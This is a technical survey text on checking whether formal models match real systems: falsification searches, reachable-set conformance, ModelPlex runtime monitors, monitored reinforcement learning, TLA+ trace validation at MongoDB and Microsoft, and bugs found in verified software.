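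This search looks for a violation of the requirement inside the model. In the braking model it can never find one, because the proof rules it out. The program may try any deceleration from 6 to 8 m/s², but never 4, because the model does not allow it. Engineers use this kind of search when a model is too complex for a proof. It can reveal a faulty design, but it provides no evidence that the model matches the real car.

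To test whether the model matches the target system, engineers have to run both and search for differences in behaviour. A difference doesn't always violate the requirement, as the car that brakes at 5.5 m/s² shows. A faulty design may also violate the requirement in the same way in the model and on the road, so that no difference appears. But if the engineers have proved that the model meets the requirement, any violation by the real car under the conditions the model covers is also a difference.

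### Conformance as a requirement

Abbas and colleagues found a way to use existing falsification programs to search for differences between the model and the target system. They run the two side by side and treat the pair as a single system. The requirement is (τ,ε)-closeness, meaning that every sample of either trace has a match in the other within a tolerance of τ in time and ε in value.

Temporal logic formulas compare values at the same moment, so Abbas and colleagues add copies of each output, shifted earlier or later by up to τ. A sample needs to match only one of these copies. The formula's robustness value is ε minus the greatest mismatch left after the best permitted shifts. If that mismatch is 0.8 m and ε is 1 m, the value is +0.2 m. A program that minimises this value therefore maximises the mismatch between the two systems.

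They tried this on two versions of a controller for a car engine's fuel supply. The detailed version used look-up tables, which the version for formal analysis replaced with polynomials. They fixed τ at 0.01 s and repeated the search for different values of ε, halving the remaining range each time, until they reached an ε of about 0.718. To get a rough idea of what to expect, they had compared the tables directly with the polynomials on random inputs and found relative errors of up to 0.41.

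They also compared a simple transmission model, built from 69 blocks, with a commercial engine model that has 56 states and simulates combustion in each cylinder. For this pair, ε was about 4.88. This number is hard to interpret because it applies to both engine speed and vehicle speed, and a difference of 4.88 is negligible in revolutions per minute but not in miles per hour. Both values of ε are only the largest differences that the searches found.

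The same method works for other relations that engineers can write as a formula. Abbas and colleagues made 15 altered versions of a navigation benchmark with 16 modes. Whenever an altered version and the original were in different modes, the two had to return to the same mode within half a second. The researchers ran 20 searches on each version, with up to 500 tests per search, and found violations of this requirement in 12 of the 15.

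When Abbas and colleagues moved the vertical boundaries between modes, the first test always revealed a difference. Small changes to the equations of motion were harder to detect. For one such version, only 13 of 20 searches found a difference. No search found a difference in the three versions with altered horizontal boundaries. The researchers concluded that these changes cannot affect conformance, but the searches alone do not prove that.

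### Comparing measurements with reachable sets

A nondeterministic model has many traces for each input, so engineers have no single output to compare measurements with. Roehm and colleagues instead compare measurements with reachable sets. For a chosen input, they record the target system's output at a series of times and compute a set that encloses the model's reachable set at each time. A recorded point that lies outside the corresponding set by more than the measurement error refutes reachset conformance.

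The test misses fewer errors when the sets fit more tightly. An earlier version by Althoff and Dolan enclosed each reachable set in a box, which checks each output separately. A box check therefore passes the car with worn brakes, because its position and speed after 2 s are each possible in the model, but not together. A shape with slanted sides can exclude this combination, but only by a few centimetres, so the sensors would have to be very accurate.

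Roehm and colleagues compared a bicycle model of an automated car with a more detailed model that has 28 continuous variables. They tried 257 values for each of two uncertainty bounds in the bicycle model, which gave about 66,000 versions. They refuted considerably more of these versions with finer shapes, which had up to 1,200 sides, than with boxes.

They generated 5,000 random manoeuvres and, instead of using robustness values to choose among them, kept those that added most to the range of states the bicycle model could reach. Four manoeuvres covered 96% of the range covered by all 5,000. These four refuted more versions than most random sets of four, but one random set refuted even more. The selection uses only the bicycle model, so it cannot predict where the detailed model will behave differently.

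### Where searches get stuck

Some search programs make small changes to the best input so far and keep any improvement. They get stuck at an input that no small change improves, even if a very different input would violate the requirement. Abbas and colleagues showed that the robustness value of their closeness formula can jump, so traces may come ever closer to a violating one while the traces' values stay positive. The researchers therefore used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse input to explore further.

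A flat robustness value also hinders the search. The combined requirement for the braking car is to stop before 50 m and slow to 1 m/s within 4.5 s. With a half-second delay, its robustness value is exactly 1 for any braking above about 5.1 m/s². The stopping distance grows as the brakes weaken, but the value does not change until the car is within a metre of the obstacle. The "and" rule hides the distance because it compares metres with metres per second and keeps only the smaller number. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, call this the scale problem. The tool ForeSee reduces it by choosing which part of the formula to work on at each stage.

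A search also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. One benchmark, a line of five cars, has 20 throttle settings and 20 brake settings. If a violation required eight particular settings to each lie in a particular tenth of their range, only one in 100 million random choices of the 40 settings would produce it.

A search guided by robustness values may miss rare mode switches. Suppose a brake controller drops to half pressure only if two wheel sensors fail within the same tenth of a second. If every other run has an ordinary robustness value, those values can't guide the search towards the fault.

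A single run of some industrial models takes hours, which limits how many attempts a search can make. A tool called ARIsTEO therefore fits a faster approximation to a few runs, searches the approximation for a violation, and checks any it finds on the original model. If the original model doesn't reproduce the violation, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the approximation. FReaK, which Khandait (2025) describes in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, works similarly but uses a linear approximation. It can therefore compute the reachable set and solve for the trace with the lowest robustness value instead of searching by trial and error.

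### Results from the annual competition

The ARCH competition compares falsification tools every year. Its benchmarks include the automatic transmission, the five cars, a pacemaker, and an aircraft's system for avoiding collisions with the ground. They test how well a tool finds violations inside a model, not whether the model matches a machine. Eight tools took part in 2026, with ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers named no winner because the tools had different strengths and not all attempted every requirement.

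The table shows how many trials succeeded for each of four requirements, with the average number of simulations per successful trial in brackets. The inputs had a fixed form, with settings that change in steps. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, GLLMPro uses a language model, and ConBO-LS uses Bayesian optimisation.

| Requirement | Random inputs | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
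| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| After a shift into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| A timing rule for the gaps between the five cars | 10 (37) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |

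Random inputs found a violation in all ten trials for 13 of the 16 requirements on the transmission and the five cars. Many of the benchmarks are therefore easy, and success on them is weak evidence that a tool can find rare faults. CRLFal did well even though its team limited it to 100 simulations per trial. Another tool, ATheNA, combines the robustness value with hints that its team wrote after studying each model, but it never found a violation of the speed limit in the first row.

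### Language models as falsifiers

GLLMPro gives OpenAI's GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the results so far, and asks for up to eight new inputs at a time. In every trial, its first attempt found an input that broke the speed limit, but on the fourth-gear requirement it needed more than three times as many simulations as choosing inputs at random.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own tool, which asks a language model for one input at a time. The tool used the smaller GPT-5 mini and was limited to 100 simulations per trial. It came first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements tested from the 2025 competition, although its competitors had up to 1,500 simulations. For six requirements, the first input it tried caused a violation in all ten trials.

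It failed in every trial on four requirements, including two about gears. Gears take only whole-number values, so the robustness value stays flat. FReaK found violations of both gear requirements in all ten trials, averaging nine simulations for one and two for the other.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt help the language model, using an even smaller model. When the prompt contained only unlabelled numbers and robustness values, the model found a violation of the speed limit in nine of ten trials, after 25 simulations on average. When they added the requirement and names such as "throttle" and "speed", it found one in every trial, after 1.4 simulations on average. The names let the model use information about cars from its training.

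Such knowledge does not explain every success. On one requirement for a controller that levitates a magnet, the smaller model found a violation on its first attempt in all ten trials, even with unlabelled numbers. FReaK, the best tool of 2025 on that requirement, needed 192 simulations on average. The benchmarks are also public, so they may have been in the language models' training data.

GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per proposal on the transmission benchmark, so the method is mainly useful when simulations are slow. Both tools used models from 2025. More capable models usually needed fewer simulations in the study by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, so newer ones would probably need even fewer.

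A language model might encode the fact that rain lengthens stopping distances, but neither tool uses this kind of knowledge. Both work only with values of inputs that engineers have already listed.

### When the second system is real

Abbas and colleagues and Roehm and colleagues compared one simulation with another. Aerts, Mousavi and Reniers did the same for a voltage converter in *A Tool Prototype for Model-Based Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Engineers can use these methods on a physical machine, but each run takes real time. If one test stop takes five minutes to prepare and carry out, 1,500 stops take 125 hours. The tyres and brakes also wear, so the car is slightly different by the last stop.

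The comparison also assumes that both systems start in the same state. If the real car starts at 20.3 m/s instead of 20, it needs about 1.2 m more to stop, given the longest delay and braking at 6 m/s². A program that looks for the largest difference may select runs with large starting errors, which are not errors in the model. Even repeated runs with the same settings differ a little, so a change in the robustness value may not be due to the new input.

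Mode switches cause a further problem because a real machine may switch slightly earlier or later than its model, and an input that is valid in one mode may be invalid in the next. Aerts and colleagues therefore generate test inputs that keep the model away from the boundaries between modes by at least the tolerances τ and ε. This keeps the tests valid but leaves out behaviour close to a switch, where a small timing error can have a large effect.

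Engineers can wet a test track, as the researchers in the brake study wetted their disc, but they cannot produce a particular fog on demand or control how other drivers behave. A search program cannot optimise a condition that nobody controls, so the engineers can only record it when it occurs.

Some tests are too dangerous to carry out. To check that a car will stop before an obstacle, engineers can brake it on an empty track, because the obstacle has no effect on the brakes. To check that an aircraft will recover just above the ground, they can test the recovery at high altitude, but they then rely on a model to predict how the aircraft will behave near the ground.

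One compromise is to search for differences between the simple model and a more detailed simulation, then repeat only the most suspicious runs on the real machine. Comparing Schiaparelli's model with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's parachute model could have revealed the violent swing before launch. However, this method misses any error that both models share.

The methods are hardest to apply to the open world. Engineers can return a car to the start of a test track and try another input, but they cannot return a city or an economy to an earlier state. They can therefore search only existing records for differences between such a system and its world model.

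### What a failed search shows

A failed search shows only that one program found no violation with a certain budget and certain kinds of input. A violation may still exist, as it did in the competition's steam condenser, which a neural network controls. In 2025 FReaK found a violation in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average, while every other tool that tried found none. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no tool found a violation that year, so the 2026 results alone could have made the controller look safe.

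For another benchmark, a synthetic model called SB2, no tool found a violation in either year, and these results don't show whether one exists.

The form of the inputs matters as much as the search method. One requirement is that after a car shifts into first gear, it must stay there for at least 2.5 s. A tool called Part-X searches for violations and estimates the share of inputs that cause them. When the inputs varied smoothly between settings, it found no violation in ten trials and estimated the share at zero. When the inputs changed in steps, it found a violation in every trial, and its bounds on the share were 22% and 59%.

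Such estimates call for caution even when a search finds violations. For one requirement on the five cars, Part-X found violations in nine of ten trials but still gave an upper bound of zero on the share of inputs that cause them. Khandait and colleagues published these bounds without analysing them in depth.

In theory, the chance that simulated annealing finds an existing violation approaches certainty as the number of tests grows. But engineers cannot use this guarantee to work out how confident to be after 1,500 tests. They also cannot apply the coverage formulas for random recordings, because each input depends on earlier results.

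Random tests can bound how often violations occur, but only for inputs drawn from the same distribution. In the transmission benchmark, ten trials of 1,500 random inputs each never broke the speed limit, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about one random input in 5,000 breaks it. But a driver who holds the throttle fully open for 20 seconds breaks it every time.

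## Checking the model while the system runs

Recordings and searches give evidence about runs in general, but the safety of a car's passengers depends on the run they are in. A model monitor checks that run as it happens. Each time new measurements arrive, it tests whether the model permits the change from the previous measurements to the new ones. Unlike the coverage formulas, this test doesn't assume that today's roads resemble the recorded ones.

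In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) describe how to derive runtime monitors from a verified hybrid model. They prove that the safety guarantee holds for as long as every step passes the monitor's check.

### What to check

The simplest monitor would test the requirement itself, that the car's position stays below 50 m, but this test would fail only once the car had hit the obstacle.

Mitsch and Platzer also reject monitoring the quantity used in the safety proof, x + v²/12, which never exceeds 43.3 m in the model, because once the limit is broken the proof no longer applies to anything the controller does next. Suppose a car on the wet road reacts instantly and brakes at 4 m/s². The quantity starts at 33.3 m and grows by a third of a metre for every metre travelled, so it passes 43.3 m only after the car has travelled 30 m. A monitor that compares successive speeds can detect the weak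 braking within a tenth of a second, after 2 m.

### Deriving the monitor for the car

Suppose sensors measure the car's position x and speed v every t = 0.1 s, without error for now. Let x⁺ and v⁺ be the next measurements. The monitor has to decide whether the model has a run that leads from the old values to the new ones. If the car brakes steadily at a m/s² during the step, then

v⁺ = v − at and x⁺ = x + vt − ½at², for some a between 6 and 8.

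The sensors do not measure a, so the monitor needs a condition that doesn't mention it. The first equation gives a = (v − v⁺)/t. Substituting this into the rest leaves

6t ≤ v − v⁺ ≤ 8t and x⁺ − x = t(v + v⁺)/2.

A braking car must lose between 0.6 and 0.8 m/s in each step, and the distance it covers must match its average speed. A cruising car must satisfy v⁺ = v and x⁺ = x + vt, and no more than half a second may have passed since the obstacle came into view. Steps in which the car begins to brake or comes to rest need similar conditions. The monitor accepts a step that meets the conditions for any of these cases.

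The model also allows braking to vary within a step, but this formula assumes it is constant. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² for the first half of a step and 6 m/s² for the second, its position differs from the formula's result by 2.5 mm and the monitor raises a false alarm. The simplification cannot cause a missed alarm, because the model also allows steady braking.

ModelPlex automates this derivation. It starts from a logical formula that holds when some run of the model connects the two measurements. The theorem prover KeYmaera X then solves the equations of motion and eliminates the unknowns until only arithmetic remains. The prover does this slow work in advance, so the running machine only has to insert numbers. Mitsch and Platzer derived a controller monitor for an adaptive cruise control system in about 3 seconds and one for a ground robot in about 23 seconds. The resulting formulas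 had 78 and 108 operators, respectively.

A short induction proves that passing preserves safety. If the first step passes, the model has a run from the first measured state to the second. If the next step passes, the model has a run from the second state to the third, and the two runs join into one. As long as every step passes, everything the car has done so far is a single run of the model. The safety proof covers all such runs, so the car is safe now. It will stay safe if its future steps fit the model, but the monitor cannot guarantee that they will.

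A monitor written by hand can easily omit a condition. In his lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, Platzer derives a monitor for a bouncing ball in flight at height x and velocity v. Eliminating time from the equations of free fall gives 2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)², where x⁺ and v⁺ are the later height and velocity. This equation expresses conservation of energy, but on its own it accepts a ball that falls at 5 m/s and a moment later rises at 5 m/s from the same height without touching the ground. The derived monitor also requires v⁺ ≤ v, because gravity can only reduce the upward velocity.

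### Bad decisions and unexpected physics

ModelPlex can also produce a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the brakes. In the model, the car must be braking by 0.5 s after the obstacle comes into view, so a controller that runs every 0.1 s can choose to keep cruising no later than 0.4 s. If it chooses to cruise after that, the monitor replaces the command with full braking before it takes effect, so the car still brakes in time.

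A monitor can detect an error in the physical model only after the world has behaved unexpectedly. Mitsch and Platzer simulated a controller error and a model error in a water tank whose controller acted every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller requested too much inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the request with an order to drain the tank. At 12 seconds an inflow that was not in the model began. The controller monitor could not detect this inflow, and the model monitor detected it only at the next measurement, 2 seconds later. The tank did not overflow, because the extra inflow was small.

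Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that a fallback can keep a system safe after either kind of alarm. After a bad decision, the fallback only has to replace the command. After a physical deviation, the theorem covers a fallback that starts from the last state before the deviation, and it assumes that the motion follows the model from then on. A car on a wet road meets neither condition, because it cannot return to where it was a tenth of a second ago and the wet road still makes its motion deviate from the model.

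ModelPlex provides some warning through a prediction monitor, which checks that the next control cycle would be safe even if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. Suppose braking might briefly drop to 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, x + v²/12 could then grow by 0.67 m in a tenth of a second, so the monitor intervenes if it exceeds 49.33 m, to keep it below 50 m. This margin is enough for a patch of oil that the car crosses in one cycle. If the whole road is slippery, x + v²/12 keeps growing after the monitor intervenes. Mitsch and Platzer stress that no monitor can guarantee safety without some bound on the deviation, because anything might happen between two measurements.

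### Noisy and missing measurements

A sensor error of a millimetre would make the car's monitor raise an alarm. The 2018 version therefore assumes each reading lies within a known distance Δ of the true value. It accepts a step if the model permits a step between some pair of true values within Δ of the two readings. The controller must then choose commands that are safe for every true value within Δ of the reading.

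This tolerance can hide a wet road. Suppose the speedometer may be off by up to 0.1 m/s, so the measured change in speed may be off by up to 0.2 m/s. In the model, the car loses 0.6 to 0.8 m/s per step, so the monitor has to accept any measured loss from 0.4 to 1.0 m/s. On the wet road, the car loses 0.4 m/s per step. If the speedometer reads correctly, the monitor never raises an alarm.

The monitor's weakness is that it starts afresh at each step. Mitsch and Platzer show that after n accepted steps, the true value may have drifted from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1). The controller would have to leave room for all of this drift, and in their example of two aircraft, doing so inhibits motion.

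They solve the problem by tracking the range of true values compatible with all the readings so far. The car's true speed at the start of braking lies between 19.9 and 20.1 m/s. After one step, the model allows 19.1 to 19.5 m/s and the reading of 19.6 allows 19.5 to 19.7, so only 19.5 remains. After the next step, the model allows 18.7 to 18.9 m/s, but the reading of 19.2 requires at least 19.1. No value fits both, so the monitor raises an alarm after 0.2 s.

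Runtime checks still miss some errors. If the brakes achieve 5.95 m/s², the car's loss of speed over the whole stop falls short of the prediction by only 0.17 m/s, which the speedometer's tolerance can explain. This error is harmless because it lengthens the stop by just 0.3 m. A sensor error larger than the model assumes is more dangerous. Many cars measure speed from the rotation of the wheels, and on ice a braked wheel can slow down or lock while the car slides on. The speedometer then shows strong braking when there is almost none. The ice makes both the brake model and the assumption about the sensor false at once.

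In a simulated water tank with noisy sensors, about 6% of the steps that the monitor accepted did not fit the model, and the monitor rejected about 7% of the steps that did fit. With perfect sensors, it classified every step correctly.

### What a fallback needs

The car with exact sensors and the longest delay starts braking 10 m after the obstacle comes into view. At the next measurement, the monitor finds that the car is slowing at 4 m/s² instead of at least 6. Even if the alarm came at the start of braking, the car would need 50 m to stop and have only 40 m left, so it still hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The monitor has correctly detected that the proof doesn't apply, but the only fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing.

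To prevent the crash, engineers need a weaker model that still describes the car when the first one fails, and a fallback they have proved safe under it. Let b be the weakest braking in this second model and d the time the fallback takes to act. If the alarm comes at position x and speed v, the car stops in time if

x + vd + v²/(2b) < 50.

With b = 4 and v = 20, the last term alone is 50 m, so the alarm would have to come before the obstacle is in view. The controller must also keep the car in states that satisfy this inequality until an alarm can arrive, including the time detection takes.

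One way to do this is to drive at 18 m/s on every road, but then the car gains nothing from being able to brake harder on dry ones. Another is to get the evidence earlier, by braking hard for a tenth of a second every so often while the road ahead is clear. If the car lost only 0.4 m/s in a test, it would slow to 18 m/s, which takes half a second and about 10 m. This protects the car only if the road doesn't become slippery between the last test and the obstacle.

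Monitors are much more useful against gradual wear. If the brake pads wear down over months, the first alarm might come when the brakes can only slow the car at 5.9 m/s². The car still stops after 43.9 m, and the driver can take it to a garage.

The fallback's guarantee also depends on a model. On ice, where braking might be 1 m/s², the weaker model fails as well. Engineers can add a third model and a more cautious fallback, but no fallback covers a failure of the last model in the chain.

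### Monitors around learning controllers

Engineers can place these monitors around a controller whose inner workings they cannot verify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. As long as the model monitor passes, the program may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. The paper proves that this restriction keeps the program safe during and after training, provided the model is accurate.

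The method was tested in a simple simulation of one car following another. After 100,000 training steps, the learned controller was run from each of 12,848 starting positions. Half of the experiments also included an error that the model did not allow for, a sudden shift in the distance between the cars with a probability of 5%.

| Controller | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
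| With monitors, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors, same simulation | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, random shifts | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors, random shifts | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all crashes, but the car usually avoided them by falling too far behind. The safety proof allows this because it does not require the controller to be useful. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitored controller fell behind less often, but in their own counts it fell behind more often.

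If the model monitor's check fails, Fulton and Platzer's algorithm lets the program choose any action, since the model that ruled some actions out is wrong. This is a poor fallback for the car, because a model that overestimates the brakes on a wet road still correctly predicts that braking helps. In a variant, Fulton and Platzer rewarded the program for returning to behaviour that the model describes. With shifts at a probability of 50%, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

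*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaces the single model with a list of candidate models. The program takes only actions that are safe under every candidate still on the list, and it deletes any candidate that an observation contradicts. If one candidate is accurate, it is never deleted, so every permitted action is safe in reality.

Suppose the car has a dry-road model with braking from 6 to 8 m/s² and a wet-road model with braking from 4 to 6. It must stay below about 18 m/s until it brakes hard once, for instance at 7 m/s², which deletes the wet-road model. It may then drive at 20 m/s. If the road later becomes wet, the next time the car brakes the dry-road model is deleted too, leaving no models. The published algorithm permits an action if it is safe under all remaining models, so a literal implementation would permit every action once none remain. The proof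 excludes this case by assuming that one of the candidate models stays accurate throughout.

These experiments were small. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) later extended the chain of proofs down to the program that runs on a robot. Safety then depends only on whether the physical model is faithful, which monitors check. *From Timed Automata to Go* combines monitors with code generated from verified models of timing, for use alongside unverified older software. Lin and colleagues' 2025 collision monitor needs no verified model, but it limits only the long-run share of wrong predictions, whereas ModelPlex gives a guarantee for the current run.

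### Can monitoring replace validation?

Monitors also appear in plans for more general AI systems. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) sets out the revised aims of a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, on using AI for mathematical modelling and proof. One item on her list is checking whether observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment and alerting people to possible safety problems. She describes this as "defense-in-depth", an additional layer of protection. The document does not specify what should happen after an alarm. If a person has to decide, the process must be slow enough to leave time for the decision. A car moving at 20 m/s, for example, would cover 50 m during a decision that took 2.5 seconds.

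Engineers could skip validating the model beforehand if the monitor's alarms caused little disruption, always came in time and led to a safe fallback. With a poor model, alarms disrupt operation often. If one step in 10,000 falls outside the model and the monitor checks ten steps a second, the machine switches to its fallback about every 17 minutes. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent alarms as a sign that engineers should revise the model. The fallback also needs its own validated model, since the first evidence of an error in that model may be the accident the fallback was meant to prevent.

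Irreversible actions are even harder to make safe by monitoring. A model monitor on the Mars lander Schiaparelli could have rejected the sudden jump in estimated height to a value below ground, and a suitable fallback might then have kept the parachute attached. But if a model is wrong about what happens after the parachute's release, monitoring can't reveal the error until after the release, so engineers have to find such errors beforehand.

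The slower a harm is to appear, the more decisions the system makes before there is any evidence of it. Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment to 1,000 new patients a month, and its world model omits a side effect that appears after two years. Every observation fits the model until then, and 24,000 people have begun the treatment by the time the first case appears. Stopping the recommendations does not help those who are already ill.

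The monitor may never raise an alarm about a quantity that no sensor measures. If the brake discs have no thermometer, for example, the monitor accepts a step as long as at least one temperature the model permits is consistent with the car's speed and position, however hot the discs really are.

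## Checking models of software against running code

The target system can also be a program. Engineers prove or check an abstract design, but the running code may do something the design doesn't allow. For example, Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data identical on several servers, has a formal specification, yet Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes errors in programs that implement it.

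Engineers often write such specifications in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables and the actions that may change them. A model checker called TLC then searches the states the specification allows, up to chosen limits, for one that violates a requirement.

*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of several databases that must all commit a transaction or all abandon it. Each database sends a coordinator a message when it is prepared, and the coordinator orders the commit once it has received a message from every database. Suppose there are three databases, and a programmer makes the coordinator count messages instead of recording who sent them. Database A sends its message, gets no reply in time and sends it again, and then B sends its own. The coordinator has counted three messages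 and orders the commit, although C isn't ready and may still abandon the transaction. TLC's result about the design is correct, but it doesn't hold for this program.

### Checking a log against a specification

Trace validation can detect this error. It has three steps:

1. Programmers add logging to the code wherever it completes a step that corresponds to an action in the specification, such as sending a message. An entry can give the action's name and the new values of variables.
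2. They run the program and merge the logs of all its processes in order of time.
3. TLC starts from the specification's initial state and looks for an action that matches the first entry, then one that matches the second, and so on. The log passes if some path through the specification matches all of it.

In the example, the specification allows a commit only when all three databases have reported, so TLC finds no action that matches the commit entry. It can show the longest part of the log that matches, and the programmers start looking for the error where that part ends.

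Some variables are too large to log or hard to read from the running program. TLC fills these in by trying the values the specification permits. The log passes if the specification allows at least one behaviour compatible with the log. Requiring the specification to allow every such behaviour would be too strict, because they include behaviours with every conceivable value of the variables that the log omits.

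Omitting information from the log makes the search longer. For a run with 12 databases and 73 log entries, TLC examined 74 states when the log contained everything and 2.5 million when it contained only the names of actions. A search that follows one path at a time and stops at the first match examined about 27,000 states.

A sparse log can also hide errors, because TLC may fill in values that the program never had. In the extreme case, a log that records only the number of steps passes if the specification allows any run of that length. The counting error is easier to catch. TLC detected it in less than a minute, even with 16 databases and a log that recorded only the names of actions.

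A log can fail because the specification is too strict, even if the code has no bug. In one case study by Cirstea and colleagues, a computer on a network could send a message to itself, which the specification had ruled out for no important reason. A log that passes is evidence of trace conformance for that run only.

### Experience at MongoDB and Microsoft

Microsoft and the database company MongoDB both tried trace validation on large existing programs whose protocols are based on Raft. In Raft, one server, the leader, keeps a list of changes that the other servers copy. A change is committed once a majority of servers have it, and after that it must never be lost.

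*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes MongoDB's attempt to check logs from hundreds of tests against all its specifications. The company gave up after two engineers had spent 10 weeks on the first specification. They had checked the logs of five handwritten tests, and one passed.

Recording the server's state at a single moment took about a month. The server does many things at once and locks different pieces of data separately, so logging code that locks them in the wrong order can bring the server to a halt. The specification was also simpler than the server. For instance, it allowed only one leader at a time, though the real protocol briefly allows two. Making the specification more realistic meant adding or changing 252 of its 345 lines. This raised the number of states from about 42,000 to 371,000, and TLC's running time from 2 seconds to 14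 minutes.

In one randomised test, the check stopped after four steps because of a flaw MongoDB already knew about, leaving more than 2,600 steps unchecked. The team had written the specification to describe the behaviour they eventually wanted, not what the server did at the time.

Microsoft had more success with its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which runs a tamper-proof ledger service, as Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) describe in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*. The team already had a test program that ran the servers one step at a time with a single clock, and they let TLC infer what the logs left out. Adding the logging took about a day, and getting most logs to pass took about two engineer-months. A second specification, of what clients can observe, took only one engineer-week, whereas Davis and colleagues had expected each further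 specification to take almost as much work as the first. However, CCF's second specification was much simpler than its first, and the team had improved TLC by then.

The whole effort uncovered six serious bugs in CCF's protocol. Five could violate safety, and the sixth could stop the system from making progress.

| Bug | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| During a change of membership, two servers could both become leader | 48 hours of model checking on a 128-core machine |
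| A leader could commit changes from an earlier leader too soon | Engineers compared the code with the specification |
| A leader could commit changes wrongly after a server rejected a message | A log failed, then TLC found a violation in the corrected specification |
| A server could delete committed changes | Engineers investigated logs that failed |
| A server could confirm changes that didn't match the leader's | Trace validation during work on the previous bug |
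| A retiring server could stop responding too early | TLC explored a more realistic specification |

The engineers found the third bug by combining logs with model checking. A leader records how many changes each server has copied. In the specification, this number stayed the same when a server rejected a message, but in the code it could fall. That difference alone broke no safety requirement. After the engineers changed the specification to match the code, TLC found a sequence of 34 states in which the leader wrongly committed a change. They turned the sequence into a test, and the code failed it. TLC explored about 100 million states of the specification, while the end-to-end tests of the program reached about 10,000.

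Ordinary tests had triggered some of these errors without detecting them. CCF's existing tests already made a server delete committed changes, but they didn't check for the deletion at the right moment. The first repair of the second bug passed every test, but TLC showed months later that the repair was unsafe.

### Testing code against a proved model

Amazon took a different approach with Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. They proved, for example, that a rule forbidding a request always overrides rules that permit it. The production code is in another language, Rust, and is more than nine times as long as the model.

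The Lean model is itself a program, so the team can use differential testing. A test program generates random rules and requests, runs both the model and the production code on them, and compares the answers. Each kind of test runs for six hours a day, usually with millions of inputs. The team also tests some properties of the Rust code directly, especially in parts that have no model.

| Method | Bugs found |
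|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | 4 |
| Comparing the code with the model | 10 |
| Testing properties of the code directly | 11 |

A disagreement between the model and the code doesn't show which is wrong. In one case, the model rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. In another, the model and the code measured text length in different units, and the team eventually dropped the feature because it confused users.

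The counts can't be used to rank the methods, because each method covered different parts of Cedar. One of the four bugs found by proof made the validator, which checks rules for errors, run forever on certain inputs. Random tests had missed it because such inputs are extremely rare. Disselkoen and colleagues list eight other bugs that the tests missed, mostly because the tests never produced malformed inputs or never called the faulty function. Even inputs that reached every line of code could test little. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the conditions in the rules were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

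When a problem is small enough, engineers can test every input instead of a random sample. MongoDB did this for a mobile database whose phone and server software, written in different languages, had to resolve conflicting edits in the same way. TLC listed every case in which three participants each make one change to a list of three elements. Davis (2025) reports in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* that the resulting 4,913 tests reached every branch of the code. Handwritten tests had reached 21% of the branches, and millions of random inputs had reached 92%.

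The project also found a new bug before any of these tests ran. An engineer had translated the code into TLA+ by hand, and TLC crashed in an endless loop of calls when one participant swapped two elements while another moved one. The original code contained the same loop.

### Bugs in verified software

Some researchers go further and prove theorems about the code itself. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report finding 16 bugs in three systems verified this way (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) during more than eight months of searching.

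| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old copy of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require that each request run only once |
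| Protocols | 0 | |

Most of these bugs came from false assumptions about the programs' environment. Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but the program sent messages that the network could lose or deliver twice, and a repeated message could overwrite a new value with an old one. Verdi's proof had no variable for memory, just as the braking model has none for rain. A function generated from the verified code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

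The bug reported in IronFleet is debatable. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and had not set out to prove that repeated requests are discarded.

The study left out bugs in hardware, operating systems and the core of the provers, so its counts partly reflect where the researchers looked. But they did search the protocols, where unverified systems have many bugs, and found none. This is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

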